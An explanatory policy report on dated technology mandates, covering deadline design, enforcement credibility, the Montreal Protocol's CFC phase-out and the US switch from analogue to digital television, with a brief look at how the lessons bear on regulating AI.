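# Government Deadlines for Adopting or Retiring Technology, and What They Teach About Regulating AI Systems

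## How a dated technology mandate works

A dated technology mandate is a binding government rule that a technology must be retired or in use by a stated day. The phase-out of leaded petrol is an old example. In 1921 an American engineer found that a lead compound kept petrol from igniting too early in the engine, and leaded fuel soon became the norm worldwide, although its dangers were known even in the 1920s. Strong medical evidence accumulated in the 1970s, and governments around the world began to announce schedules that cut production and use in steps and set a final date. Rinscheid, Trencher and Rosenbloom describe this history in a chapter of Koretsky and Stegmaier's *Technologies in Decline*. The phase-out took decades, and the last filling stations to sell leaded petrol for cars, in Algeria, stopped in July 2021.

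A phase-out mandate orders an end to making, selling, using or supporting something by a date, while an adoption mandate orders people to have something in use by a date. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that keeps a database of climate policies, classifies both as "technology standards", meaning rules that require or prohibit a given input, technology or design. Scholars often use "phase-out" more narrowly, for a decline in steps. *Phase-out*, a literature review by Trencher, Rinscheid and colleagues, distinguishes it from bans and moratoria, which have no sequence, and from a phase-down, which aims to reduce something without ending it. Because this report compares deadlines, it also counts abrupt bans that have a date.

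### The parts of a mandate

A hypothetical rule bans the sale of new gas boilers from 1 January 2030. It specifies an object (the boiler), a forbidden act (selling) and a start date. It might also exempt hospitals, offer households a grant towards a heat pump, and fine any shop that breaks the ban.

A mandate can target a device, a substance such as the lead in petrol, or a practice. A 1970s policy of the US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, set 1981 as the year to end the dumping of industrial and municipal waste at sea. A mandate can also target one use of something otherwise lawful, or a named supplier, in which case the same part is legal from one company and illegal from another. A narrow target allows similar technologies to replace it. For example, a rush to gas followed phase-outs of coal and nuclear power (Trencher et al.).

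An exemption is permission that lawmakers write into the rule from the start for some users or uses to continue. An extension is extra time that the government grants later. The hospital that still has its boiler in 2031 may have either, but it could plan around an exemption, whereas it could only hope for an extension. Many rules also set interim milestones, which are smaller obligations due before the final date.

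Compensation is public money for owners, operators or users who bear the cost of complying. According to Trencher and colleagues, writers on fossil-fuel phase-outs also put much weight on retraining workers and building new industries. The size of the penalty for breaking the rule matters more than its existence. If a shop earns 800 euros on a boiler and the fine for selling it is 500, the shop still profits and the rule works as a tax on boilers.

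### Sale bans and use bans

Suppose the country has 15 million gas boilers, each lasts 15 years, and households replace a million a year. Under the sale ban, the total falls by a million a year from 2030. In 2035, two-thirds of the boilers are still running, and the last one is retired in 2045. The phase-out would probably take longer, because some households will keep repairing an old boiler if a heat pump costs more.

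A ban on use from the same day would rid the country of gas boilers at once, but it would make households scrap machines with, on average, half their lives left. At 2,000 euros a boiler, that would waste about 15 billion euros of equipment, and people would ask the government to pay for it. A sale ban avoids this cost by grandfathering, which means exempting units already installed.

Lead time, the time between a rule's adoption and its deadline, narrows the difference. If the government announces the use ban 15 years ahead, every boiler already installed wears out before the ban takes effect. Only people who buy after the announcement lose anything, and they have warning of the ban when they buy.

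The longer a product lasts, the longer a sales ban takes to end its use. Drivers burn a tank of petrol within weeks, so the use of leaded petrol ended soon after sales did. Cars last much longer. In *Technology discontinuation as a continuous process*, a history of attempts to get rid of diesel cars, Sardo and Pfotenhauer note that plans to ban new combustion engines leave considerable uncertainty about the fate of older cars.

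A ban on making a product applies earlier in the supply chain, so existing stocks (or imports, if the rule covers only domestic factories) can keep shops supplied for a while. A ban on support stops repairs, spare parts or software updates, so the machine still works the day after the deadline but gets a little worse each year. Adoption mandates also differ in how quickly they change what is in use. A requirement that new products carry a safety device spreads the device only as old products are replaced, while a requirement to fit it to everything already in service takes effect on the deadline, at much greater cost.

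### Fixed and conditional dates

A mandate can set a fixed date, which applies whether or not people are ready, or a conditional date, which moves if a stated test is not met. For example, a government could end an old broadcast signal on 1 January, or it could wait until nine households in ten own a receiver for the new one.

The European Union recently considered both designs for the same rules. Its AI Act places duties on "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category for AI used in listed sensitive areas, such as credit scoring, or as a safety part of regulated products. The duties for the listed areas were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed to tie the start to the availability of technical standards and other support. According to the law firm Kennedys in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, the duties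 would apply six months after the Commission decided that adequate support existed, and no later than 2 December 2027. A decision on 1 March 2027, for example, would have started the duties on 1 September. A decision after early June would not have changed the start date. For AI inside certain products, the interval was twelve months and the latest start date was 2 August 2028.

A conditional date avoids imposing an order that nobody can yet obey, but it makes planning harder. The Society for Computers and Law noted the uncertain timing as soon as the proposal appeared, in *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025). In comments to the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, Denmark preferred "definitive deadlines" and wanted official guidance at least six months before them. The lawmakers also chose definitive deadlines. According to Leaseurope,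 the European leasing federation, the text they adopted in June 2026 drops the test and keeps the two backstops as fixed dates.

Who controls the test also matters. In the Commission's proposal, a public body controlled it. If the test instead measures whether the people under the obligation are ready, their own delay pushes the date back.

### The problem of belief

A fixed date can move too, because the government that set it can change it. Firms know this, and it affects whether they prepare.

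Suppose a firm must spend 40 million euros, which it cannot recover, to develop a substitute, and will lose 100 million if the deadline is enforced and it has no substitute. If the firm puts the chance of enforcement at *p*, waiting costs it 100*p* million on average, so it develops the substitute only if *p* is above 0.4.

The probability of enforcement, *p*, depends on the firms' own choices, because the government decides after it has seen who prepared. Suppose two such firms, A and B, are subject to one rule. Enforcing it would avoid harm worth 120 million euros to the public. Each unprepared firm would also cost the public 70 million euros on the day of enforcement, in shortages and lost jobs, in addition to the firm's own loss. The government enforces if the gain is larger than the cost.

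| Who prepares | Public cost of enforcing (million euros) | Government's choice | A's loss | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | Enforces | 40 | 40 |
| Only A | 70 | Enforces | 40 | 100 |
| Only B | 70 | Enforces | 100 | 40 |
| Neither | 140 | Relents | 0 | 0 |

If A expects B to prepare, A loses 40 million by preparing and 100 million by waiting, so it prepares. If A expects B to wait, A loses 40 million by preparing and nothing by waiting, so it waits. B reasons the same way. The same rule therefore has two stable outcomes. Either both firms prepare and the date holds, or neither prepares and the date does not hold. The firms are better off if neither prepares, but the public as a whole is better off by 40 million if both do, because that avoids 120 million of harm and the firms spend 80 million.

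If the public cost of each unprepared firm rises from 70 to 130, a single laggard is enough to make the government relent. Each firm can then prevent enforcement by itself, and neither prepares. If the cost falls to 50, the government enforces even when nobody is ready (100 is less than 120). The deadline is then credible, because both firms expect enforcement and so prepare. A grant has a more limited effect. If the state pays half the cost of the substitute, a doubtful firm needs only a 20% chance of enforcement to go ahead, but in the original table a firm that is sure the other will wait still waits. In this example, it works better to make enforcement less painful for the government, which could include a narrow exemption for the hardest cases.

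The example simplifies two results from environmental economics. *Correct (and misleading) arguments for using market based pollution control policies* (Karp 2008) studies an industry of many small firms and a regulator who sets pollution limits after the firms have invested. The more firms invest, the cheaper it becomes to cut pollution and the stricter the limit, which in turn makes investment more worthwhile. In the simplest case, either all the firms invest or none do. A firm cannot predict what its rivals will do, so it cannot predict what the regulator will do either, and to the firm this looks just like political uncertainty. *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems* (Gersbach and Glazer 1999) studies firms that deliberately hold back investment to force the regulator to drop the rule.

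Both papers recommend tradeable permits. Gersbach and Glazer show that with permits there is an equilibrium in which every firm invests and the government goes through with the rule, even if nobody trades. Karp argues that when other firms invest, the price of a permit falls and so does the reward for investing, which removes the all-or-nothing pattern. It is less clear how much permits would help with a mandate. They suit emissions, which can be measured in quantities, but a ban on a certain supplier's equipment leaves little to trade. Karp also finds that when firms have slightly different private information about the market, there is only one outcome instead of two, and it is efficient given the rule. The trap in the table may therefore overstate how evenly balanced real industries are.

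Most of the other evidence on belief also comes from models. In *Random carbon tax policy and investment into emission abatement technologies* (2024), a producer who doubts an announced tax rise invests substantially less than one who trusts it, even when both later face the same tax. *Feasible climate policies in a democracy with a climate-denying party* (2024) simulates a ban on new fossil-fuel power plants, announced in 2020 to start in 2036. Whenever a hostile party takes office, it revokes the announcement and the electricity company stops preparing. If that party governed for six of the 16 years, the ban would start in 2042. A long lead time gives firms time to adapt, but it also leaves time for an election to interrupt the policy. Yet most of the ban's useful effect in the simulation comes before it starts, because the company builds green plants to prepare and their price falls.

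The undergraduate thesis *Regulatory hold-up in the European car industry* (Petersson, 2026) describes how the European Commission in 2025, after pressure from the industry, gave carmakers until 2027 to comply with emission standards announced in 2019. Manufacturers that had already spent heavily on electric cars objected that this weakened the credibility of the rules. They were in the same position as firm A, whose 40 million becomes a loss if the government relents after the firm has paid.

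### Four outcomes

A mandate is *met* if the technology has been retired or adopted, as required, by the deadline in the original rule, apart from any exemptions that rule contained. If half the country's shops ignore the boiler rule in 2030, the mandate has not been met, even though the rule is in force.

A mandate has *slipped* if the obligation stays the same but falls due later. Parliament might move the boiler date to 2032, or officials might grant so many individual extensions that the 2030 deadline no longer applies in practice. The high-risk duties in the EU's AI Act slipped by 16 months for the listed areas. Petersson similarly describes the 2025 relief for carmakers as a delay that left the overall targets unchanged.

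A *weakened* mandate still has a date but demands less than it did at adoption. The government might add an exemption for rural homes in 2029, or cut the fine to a level that shops can afford.

A mandate is *abandoned* when the government repeals it, or stops enforcing it and sets no new deadline. One example is Sweden's reversal of its nuclear phase-out, which *From terminating to transforming* (Rinscheid, Rosenbloom and colleagues, 2021) gives as a warning.

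Several of these words can apply to one mandate. A date can slip twice before the government abandons the rule, and one amendment can both postpone and weaken a rule. A mandate that reaches its goal only by a postponed date has slipped and does not qualify as met, because only the first date counts.

### What the research covers

Research on phase-outs is extensive, recent and mostly about the environment. Trencher and colleagues coded 870 publications that appeared between 1970 and 2021, more than a quarter of them in the last two years of that period. Of these publications, 61% covered phasing out substances such as lead and pesticides, 31% covered technologies such as nuclear plants and light bulbs, and 5% covered processes.

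Some of the environmental slant comes from how the reviewers chose papers. They searched for papers that mentioned the environment, sustainability or climate, and left out phase-outs undertaken purely for health, fiscal or national security reasons, such as an order to remove a foreign supplier's equipment on security grounds. Sardo and Pfotenhauer, who did not start from that search, also find the most extensive scholarship on ending technologies in innovation and transition studies, particularly work on sustainability. Trencher and colleagues found that scholars tend to study one well-known target at a time and that, apart from a few comparative studies, there is little knowledge of which instruments work better than others.

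Studies of AI rules seldom draw on this work and tend to look for precedents in arms control and treaties. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews a group of studies that look to the history of nuclear technology. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examines the terms on which eight sets of agreements end or let states leave. These agreements include the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also discusses briefly as a case of successful cooperation.

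A separate line of research on how AI systems end studies organisations' decisions to stop. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) defines abandonment as a decision "from above", usually after calls "from below". In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) sort the reasons for dropping an AI project into six categories, one of which is legal and regulatory concerns. In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) examines what remains after a system is gone, such as skewed records and staff who have lost the habit of judging for themselves. Frimpong draws comparisons with software maintenance and with the way regulators retire aircraft and medical devices, but not with the phase-outs of coal, lead or CFCs.

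## Ending CFCs under the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are synthetic compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They do not burn and are barely toxic, and from the 1930s manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol cans, insulating foam and solvents. They are so stable that they survive the slow drift up to the stratosphere, where a thin layer of ozone absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. There, ultraviolet light breaks the molecules apart and frees their chlorine. In the simplest cycle, a chlorine atom removes an oxygen atom from ozone (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂), and the resulting ClO reacts with a free oxygen atom and releases the chlorine (ClO + O → Cl + O₂). Because the chlorine survives, one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and more people get skin cancer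 and cataracts.

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted in 1974 that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, the "ozone hole". Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that controls ozone-depleting substances, in September 1987, before researchers had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole. The protocol is the clearest success among technology deadlines, because nearly every country met its dates for CFCs and governments moved the most important date earlier.

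### A schedule that tightened

The first agreement only halved CFC use. *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol*, a page from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), describes how later meetings tightened the agreement.

| Agreed | Developed countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1987, Montreal | Halve consumption from its 1986 level by 1998 | May delay by ten years |
| 1990, London | Full phase-out by 2000 | Full phase-out by 2010 |
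| 1992, Copenhagen | Full phase-out by the start of 1996 | 2010, unchanged |

The London meeting gave industry in rich countries nine and a half years to phase out CFCs. The Copenhagen meeting then cut the remaining time from seven years to three. Firms that had put off converting in the hope that governments would relent instead had four fewer years to do it.

"Consumption" here means production plus imports minus exports (EPA, 2015), so the treaty controls only new supply. Mechanics could still refill old fridges from stock or with recycled gas, and the CFCs already in equipment took decades to disappear. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, estimate that products, mostly foam, still held 1.42 million tonnes of CFC-11 in 2008. Emissions of CFC-11 peaked at about 350,000 tonnes a year in the late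 1980s. They were still 54,000 tonnes a year between 2002 and 2012, although countries reported almost no production after 2006.

Russia was the one large failure among the countries bound by the 1996 date. Its factories stopped making CFCs only at the end of 2000, with foreign money. Developing countries met the 2010 date. The Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, puts the phase-out of all ozone-depleting substances at 99.5% so far. The ozone layer is recovering more slowly, and EPA expects it to heal fully near the middle of the century. NOAA (2026), the US atmospheric agency, attributes this year's greater ozone loss to weather and considers the long-term recovery on track.

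### Why governments could move the date forward

The structure of the industry is part of the explanation. *What does it take to ban a thing?*, a forum post that draws on secondary accounts, reports that eighteen chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs in the early 1980s, mainly in the United States, Britain, France and Japan. The American firm DuPont made about a quarter of the total, but CFCs were only 3% of its sales. Regulators could track the output of so few firms, and the largest could afford to stop selling CFCs.

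DuPont opposed controls on CFCs until 1986. One account attributes DuPont's change of mind to substitutes. The United States had banned non-essential CFC aerosols in 1978, so American firms had started looking for alternatives early, and a worldwide ban would open the European market to them. European governments resisted controls until their own companies, such as ICI in Britain, had substitutes too.

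This account overstates how ready the replacements were. In 1986 DuPont said it could have substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them, and it did not promise to stop making CFCs until March 1988, six months after the signing. So in 1987 firms could foresee substitutes but had not finished developing them, and the treaty gave them a reason to do so. Their progress then made a stricter date easier to accept, the reverse of the trap in which each firm waits because it expects the others to wait.

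The treaty also made its dates easy to change. The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* requires expert panels to review the science, the technology and the costs at least every four years, beginning in 1990. After a review, the parties can bring forward the date for a substance the treaty already controls. This "adjustment" binds every party without a new round of ratification. The text allows a two-thirds majority to decide, although a UNEP record from July 2026 indicates that the parties have always reached consensus. The summary of the latest review is already public, and NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the date for the full report.

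Members could not trade CFCs with non-members. According to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*, this rule was intended to stop producers from moving their factories to countries that had not signed. It also meant that a country outside the treaty would lose its foreign supply as more of its trading partners joined. Every member of the United Nations has since ratified the treaty.

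In the United States, EPA enforced the cuts by giving producers and importers tradable allowances, the kind of permit recommended by Karp and by Gersbach and Glazer. Congress also taxed CFCs from 1990, so buyers faced higher prices well before the ban.

All these conditions held at the same time, so the CFC case alone cannot show which of them mattered most.

### Paying developing countries to convert

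Companies in rich countries paid for their own conversion. Developing countries had contributed little to the damage and had less money, so the London meeting set up the Multilateral Fund to help them. Rich countries pay into it every three years. The fund began work in 1991 with a three-year budget of $160 million, which rose to $510 million for the next three years, according to its own figures.

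The fund pays the extra, or "incremental," cost of complying. If a fridge factory's new production line would cost $1 million with CFCs and $1.4 million without them, the fund can cover the $400,000 difference. It has paid for chemical plants to close as well as for factories to convert. In 1999 its committee approved $150 million for China to shut down all of its CFC production.

The fund's rules for its current work on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) are more detailed. HFCs are refrigerants that replaced CFCs, and they warm the climate but do not destroy ozone. Factories that use HFCs can receive money for new equipment, patents, safety measures and, for a limited time, higher running costs, while producers that shut down can receive money for lost profit, dismantling and compensation for displaced workers (Multilateral Fund, 2025). The limit on funding depends on the kind of factory. For household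 fridges it is $13.76 per kilogram of HFC, so a factory that uses 50 tonnes a year could receive up to $688,000.

Two of the rules guard against abuse. Production capacity installed after a cut-off date (2020 for one group of countries, 2024 for another) does not qualify for funding, which removes the incentive to build a dirty factory and then be paid to clean it up. While a country uses the exemption for very hot climates, the exempted HFCs do not qualify either.

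By the end of 2025, donors had pledged $5.14 billion to the Multilateral Fund, which had approved $4.49 billion and paid out $3.90 billion, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. Of the $4.28 billion approved by mid-2025, about 61% went to Asia and the Pacific. By then, the projects had eliminated 498,605 tonnes of ozone-depleting production and consumption, weighted by how much each substance harms the ozone layer relative to CFC-11. That is about $8,600 a tonne, or somewhat less excluding the money for HFCs.

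Some of the money goes to converting the same factory twice. Many firms replaced CFCs with HCFCs, which damage ozone less, or with HFCs, and the parties later added both to the treaty's list of controlled substances. Under the current rules, a firm that converted from CFCs to HFCs can get help to convert again. A cleaner option existed by 1992, when engineers working with Greenpeace built a fridge that ran on hydrocarbons, which don't harm ozone and do little harm to the climate. According to the forum post, more than a billion such fridges are now in use.

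Donors are becoming less generous. During the negotiations, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that the treaty's technical panel estimated developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029. In November 2026 the parties settled on $695 million, of which only $360 million is new money. The total is a little over half of the panel's lowest estimate, though the Ozone Secretariat calls it adequate.

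### Inhalers and strawberries

The parties could exempt a use of CFCs from the phase-out only if they found it "essential", meaning that it was necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and had no feasible alternative. The main exempted use in the United States was asthma inhalers, which used CFCs to propel the medicine. Inhalers took a few thousand tonnes of CFCs a year at first, on the order of 1% of US consumption in 1986.

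The US Food and Drug Administration then withdrew the exemption one medicine at a time, once patients had an adequate alternative. It ended sales of CFC versions of albuterol, the most common reliever, after 2008, and of the last two CFC inhalers at the end of 2013. The exemption had lasted 18 years past the 1996 deadline. Most replacements use HFCs, which warm the climate. When the parties met in July 2026, their agenda included inhalers with propellants that warm it less, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

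Methyl bromide, a gas that farmers inject into soil to kill pests before planting, was harder to phase out than CFCs. It falls under the same treaty, with the same reviews and trade rules, but its users were thousands of growers with different soils and pests, and no single substitute worked for all of them. US law originally required production to end in 2001, but before that deadline arrived, Congress moved it to 2005 to match the treaty.

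After 2005 growers could apply for a "critical use" exemption. According to EPA's *Methyl Bromide*, a use qualifies if losing the gas would cause a significant market disruption and no technically and economically feasible alternative exists. The table shows the critical uses the parties authorised for the United States, from EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*. The tonnages are approximate and assume a baseline of 25,500 tonnes, which was US consumption in 1991. The last column gives the stock left over from before 2005.

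| Year | Authorised, % of baseline | Authorised, tonnes | Old stock at year's end, tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 37 | 9,400 | 9,974 |
| 2006 | 32 | 8,200 | 7,941 |
| 2007 | 26 | 6,600 | 6,458 |
| 2008 | 21 | 5,400 | 4,271 |
| 2009 | 16.7 | 4,300 | 3,064 |
| 2010 | 12.7 | 3,200 | 1,803 |
| 2011 | 8.1 | 2,100 | 1,249 |
| 2012 | 4.0 | 1,000 | 627 |

The interim milestone for 2003 and 2004 had capped new supply at 30% of the baseline. For 2005, the first year after the phase-out, the parties authorised more use than the 2004 cap on new supply, though some of it was to come from stock. At the end of 2004 the United States held 12,994 tonnes in stock, more than all the critical uses authorised for 2005. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued EPA for allowing new production while so much was in storage. A federal appeals court rejected the challenge in 2006, ruling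 that the parties' yearly decisions are not law that US courts can enforce.

The critical-use exemption ended for US growers after 2016, when only California strawberry growers and producers of dry-cured pork still qualified, for about 235 tonnes. It lasted 12 years, six fewer than the inhaler exemption, but covered a far larger share of the original use. The wording of the test probably contributed, because growers who delayed switching made a market disruption more likely and so strengthened their own case. However, the alternatives were often worse, and the amounts fell every year, so the exemption worked as a slow phase-down that began at the phase-out deadline.

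A separate exemption, for fumigating goods such as logs against pests before they cross borders, has no end date. The treaty's allowance for "feedstock", meaning controlled chemicals that factories use up in making something else, has no end date either, and some feedstock leaks. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that rising feedstock emissions, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

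### New CFC-11 in the air

Governments report their own production and trade to the Ozone Secretariat. When a country misses a target, a committee of parties usually agrees on a plan with it and helps pay for it. The procedure depends on honest reporting, and for several years after 2012 the reported figures for CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, were wrong.

Scientists found the problem by measuring air at remote sites. Montzka, of NOAA, and his colleagues had expected CFC-11 concentrations to fall faster after 2002 as old foam ran out of gas. Instead, concentrations fell by a steady 2.1 parts per trillion a year until 2012, and then at about half that rate.

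The team considered explanations other than new production. Three separate measurement systems showed the slowdown, so a faulty instrument was unlikely. A change in air circulation could have kept more of the gas in the lower atmosphere, and computer models suggested that this might account for up to half of the apparent rise in emissions. It could not explain the whole rise, because the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown by 50%, and the models reproduced such growth only when emissions increased. Old foam was also an unlikely source, because it would have had to release its gas at twice the earlier rate.

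The best clue to the location came from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. After 2012, autumn air samples there that contained extra CFC-11 also contained extra amounts of industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large quantities, and the winds that carried them had passed over that region. Montzka and colleagues estimated that emissions had risen by about a quarter, or 13 ± 5 gigagrams a year, and suspected unreported new production. *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions* (2020) later tested the old-stock explanation with a different statistical method and also found that reported production could not explain the increase.

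Two months after the 2018 paper, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, published evidence that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had used CFC-11 to make foam. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) then narrowed down the source using frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which lie downwind of China for part of the year. The researchers used weather models to work out where the air in each CFC-11 spike had been, and combined many spikes to estimate emissions by region. Emissions from eastern China were 7 ± 3 gigagrams a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, and the increase came mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. The rest remains untraced because many parts of the world have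 no monitoring station close enough.

China inspected foam makers and acted against illegal producers, and CFC-11 emissions fell quickly. In 2021 a second paper by Montzka and colleagues reported that global emissions had dropped by 18 gigagrams between 2018 and 2019, to 52 gigagrams, about the level before the rise. A companion paper by Park and colleagues found that eastern China's emissions were back below their 2008–2012 average. It also found that emissions there of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, had fallen a year or two before those of CFC-11, as expected if illegal factories had closed. Some of the illegal gas remains in the walls of buildings and will leak for decades, but both papers concluded that the ozone layer's recovery had probably not been seriously delayed.

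In this episode enforcement worked, but about six years passed between the start of the new emissions and the first sharp fall. Nobody had designed the measuring stations to police the treaty, and detection depended partly on where they happened to be. Other gases show signs of similar problems. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* used some 12,000 air samples and estimated that the region was still emitting about 7.6 gigagrams of carbon tetrachloride a year. Measured emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, also do not match what countries report, and in November 2026 the parties responded by encouraging countries to share their data voluntarily.

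The Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026) announced $9.25 million for three pilot monitoring projects. But at the November meeting, the parties could not agree on how new stations in poorly covered regions would operate and adopted no decision. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that the existing network is shrinking and that the World Meteorological Organization, the UN's weather agency, warned in September that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing.

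## The US switch from analogue to digital television

The US Congress postponed its deadline for ending analogue television twice, from 31 December 2006 to 17 February 2009 and then to 12 June 2009, whereas the parties to the Montreal Protocol brought their CFC deadline forward. Full-power stations, the country's main broadcasters, met the final deadline. Many small rural stations were exempt and stayed analogue for another twelve years.

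An analogue broadcast carries pictures and sound as a continuously varying signal, while a digital one carries them as a stream of zeros and ones. Stations can compress the digital stream, so a channel that used to hold one programme can hold one in high definition or as many as six of ordinary quality. To switch, stations had to build digital transmitters. Analogue televisions could not decode the new signal, so households that relied on an aerial had to buy a converter box or a new television, or subscribe to cable or satellite.

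### Why the government wanted the airwaves back

Under a 1996 law, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, gave about 1,600 stations a second channel for digital broadcasts. Each station could keep its analogue channel in the meantime and was to return one of the two when the switch was complete. The FCC estimated the commercial value of the new channels at between $11 billion and $70 billion, but Congress decided against auctioning them.

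The switch would free 108 megahertz of spectrum. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Digital Television Transition* (2007) that 24 megahertz would go to emergency services. Their need looked more pressing after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The government meant to auction the rest to wireless companies. *The Digital TV Transition* (Kruger and Moore, 2006) lists forecasts of between $10 billion and $30 billion for the sale, which eventually raised about $19 billion. Before the money arrived, Congress allocated $7.4 billion to the Treasury's general fund, up to $1 billion to emergency radio and up to $1.5 billion to helping viewers with the switch.

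The 1997 law that set the 2006 date also ordered the FCC to finish auctioning the airwaves by September 2002, more than four years before the stations were due to leave them. The Congressional Budget Office worried that companies would bid less for airwaves they could not use for years, and in 2002 Congress cancelled the auction deadline. TV Technology's *Public Law 107-195*, a sceptical commentary from early 2006, points out that the cancelled deadline was the only date in the 1997 law without exceptions.

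### The 85% test

The end of 2006 was a conditional date. The FCC had to extend it for any station that asked, if one of three things was true of the local market:

- a station affiliated with one of the four largest networks was not yet broadcasting digitally
- converter boxes were not generally available
- fewer than 85% of homes could receive digital television

GAO's *Telecommunications* (2002) reports that most industry experts expected the third condition to keep most markets analogue past 2006. One reason was how the law counted cable homes. More than two-thirds of Americans got their television by cable, and a cable home without its own digital receiver counted as ready only if the cable company carried a digital channel from every local station that broadcast one. If a market had ten such stations and the cable company carried the digital channels of only nine, the only subscribers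 who counted were those who had bought a digital set or box. Cable companies did not want to use scarce capacity to duplicate channels they already carried, and the deadline did not bind them.

People were also buying digital sets too slowly to meet the deadline. In 2001, equipment that could receive digital broadcasts made up less than 1% of television sales. Americans owned about 250 million older sets, nearly all analogue, and a set lasted about ten years. The FCC ordered manufacturers to put digital tuners in almost all new televisions by July 2007, six months after the deadline. In 2005, its staff estimated that the country would not be ready until 2032 if it waited for analogue sets to wear out, according to TV Technology's *Looking Out for Number Two*.

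About three-quarters of the 1,240 commercial stations also missed a May 2002 deadline to start digital broadcasts. The Congressional Research Service counted 843 requests for more time. The FCC granted 772 of them and admonished the other 71 stations. It later gave a second extension to most of the stations that asked again.

By late 2002 the FCC had not decided what counted as a market, or how to find out what equipment people owned. Even in a market that passed the 85% test, up to 15% of homes could lose some or all of their channels, which nationwide meant nearly 16 million households. GAO doubted that politicians would accept this. A few years earlier, satellite subscribers had written to Congress in large numbers when court rulings threatened to cut off certain channels for about 2 million of them. Nobody had a duty to get a market to 85%, and few people could have expected the government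 to act on the test.

One station's early switch suggests how unready the market was. KCSM, a public station in San Mateo, California, lost the lease on its analogue tower and went digital-only in May 2004. It lost 38% of its audience, although more than 80% of homes in its market had cable and the station had warned viewers, trained staff to answer questions and contacted local shops. Afterwards a retailer begged KCSM to stop sending customers, because he had nothing to sell them. Manufacturers saw little demand for converter boxes, since most homes had cable and new sets would soon have digital tuners.

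### A fixed date and a coupon

In 2004 FCC staff proposed to move the date to 2009 and to count cable and satellite homes as ready even if they watched a converted signal on an analogue set. Much of the progress towards the 85% threshold would then have come from the change in counting. Broadcasters objected that people would have less reason to buy digital sets, and that poorer viewers with aerials would lose their television service. Congress also looked at Berlin, which had switched in 2003. GAO attributed Berlin's success to a large information campaign, subsidised boxes for low-income households and a near date that people knew about.

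Congress then dropped all three conditions in the Deficit Reduction Act of 2005 and set a fixed date of 17 February 2009. The House had wanted the end of 2008, and the Senate 7 April 2009. Stations and viewers had three years' notice.

Full-power stations paid for their own conversion, which their trade association put at $10 billion to $16 billion in total. The government compensated viewers instead. From 1 January 2008, any household could ask for up to two $40 coupons towards a basic converter box, which cost $40 to $70. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, ran the scheme. It first wanted to limit coupons to homes that relied on an aerial, but no list of such homes existed, and estimates of their number ranged from 11 million to 21 million. Under the compromise described in NTIA's *Outside the Box* (2010), everyone could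 apply for the first $890 million of coupons, and the last $450 million was for homes that certified they had no pay television.

No cheap converter boxes were on sale when the law passed. NTIA published a specification in March 2007 that ruled out extras such as hard drives, and the first certified boxes reached shops eleven months later. NTIA eventually certified more than 190. Manufacturers had gained a fixed switch-off date and subsidised customers at the same time, so it is hard to tell which mattered more.

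### Why the coupons ran out

By law, NTIA could not commit more than $1.34 billion to coupons. Each coupon counted as $40 against that limit until it expired, 90 days after NTIA mailed it, even if nobody meant to use it.

GAO's *Digital Television Transition* (2008), published on 16 September, warned of a rush for coupons. Up to 35% of households had at least one set that might stop working, but only 9% had requested coupons by June. GAO found that NTIA had "no specific plans" for a surge and already had trouble posting coupons within the promised 10 to 15 days. A week later, Mark Goldstein, GAO's director for the subject, told the Senate that the share of households requesting coupons had reached only 13% by the end of August (Goldstein, *Digital Television Transition*, 2008).

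NTIA then drew up a plan for the last 100 days, and GAO recorded its recommendation as implemented. NTIA's *Digital TV Transition & Public Safety* page lists a document dated 6 November with the goal of distributing more than 50 million coupons without a large backlog. Meanwhile, the agency urged people to "Apply, Buy, and Try", and viewers requested 12.2 million coupons in November and December. On 5 January 2009, NTIA announced that it had reached the ceiling and would put new applicants on a waiting list.

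TV Technology's *NTIA statistics reveal status of DTV converter coupon program* gives figures from ten days later. People had redeemed 19.8 million coupons, another 11 million were still valid, and about 2 million more were on their way. At $40 each, these came to about $1.31 billion, which left nothing to commit, although the government had paid out only $757 million. Of the coupons that people had either used or let lapse, four in ten had lapsed. If the outstanding coupons lapsed at the same rate, they would free some $200 million, but that would take three months, and the deadline was one month away.

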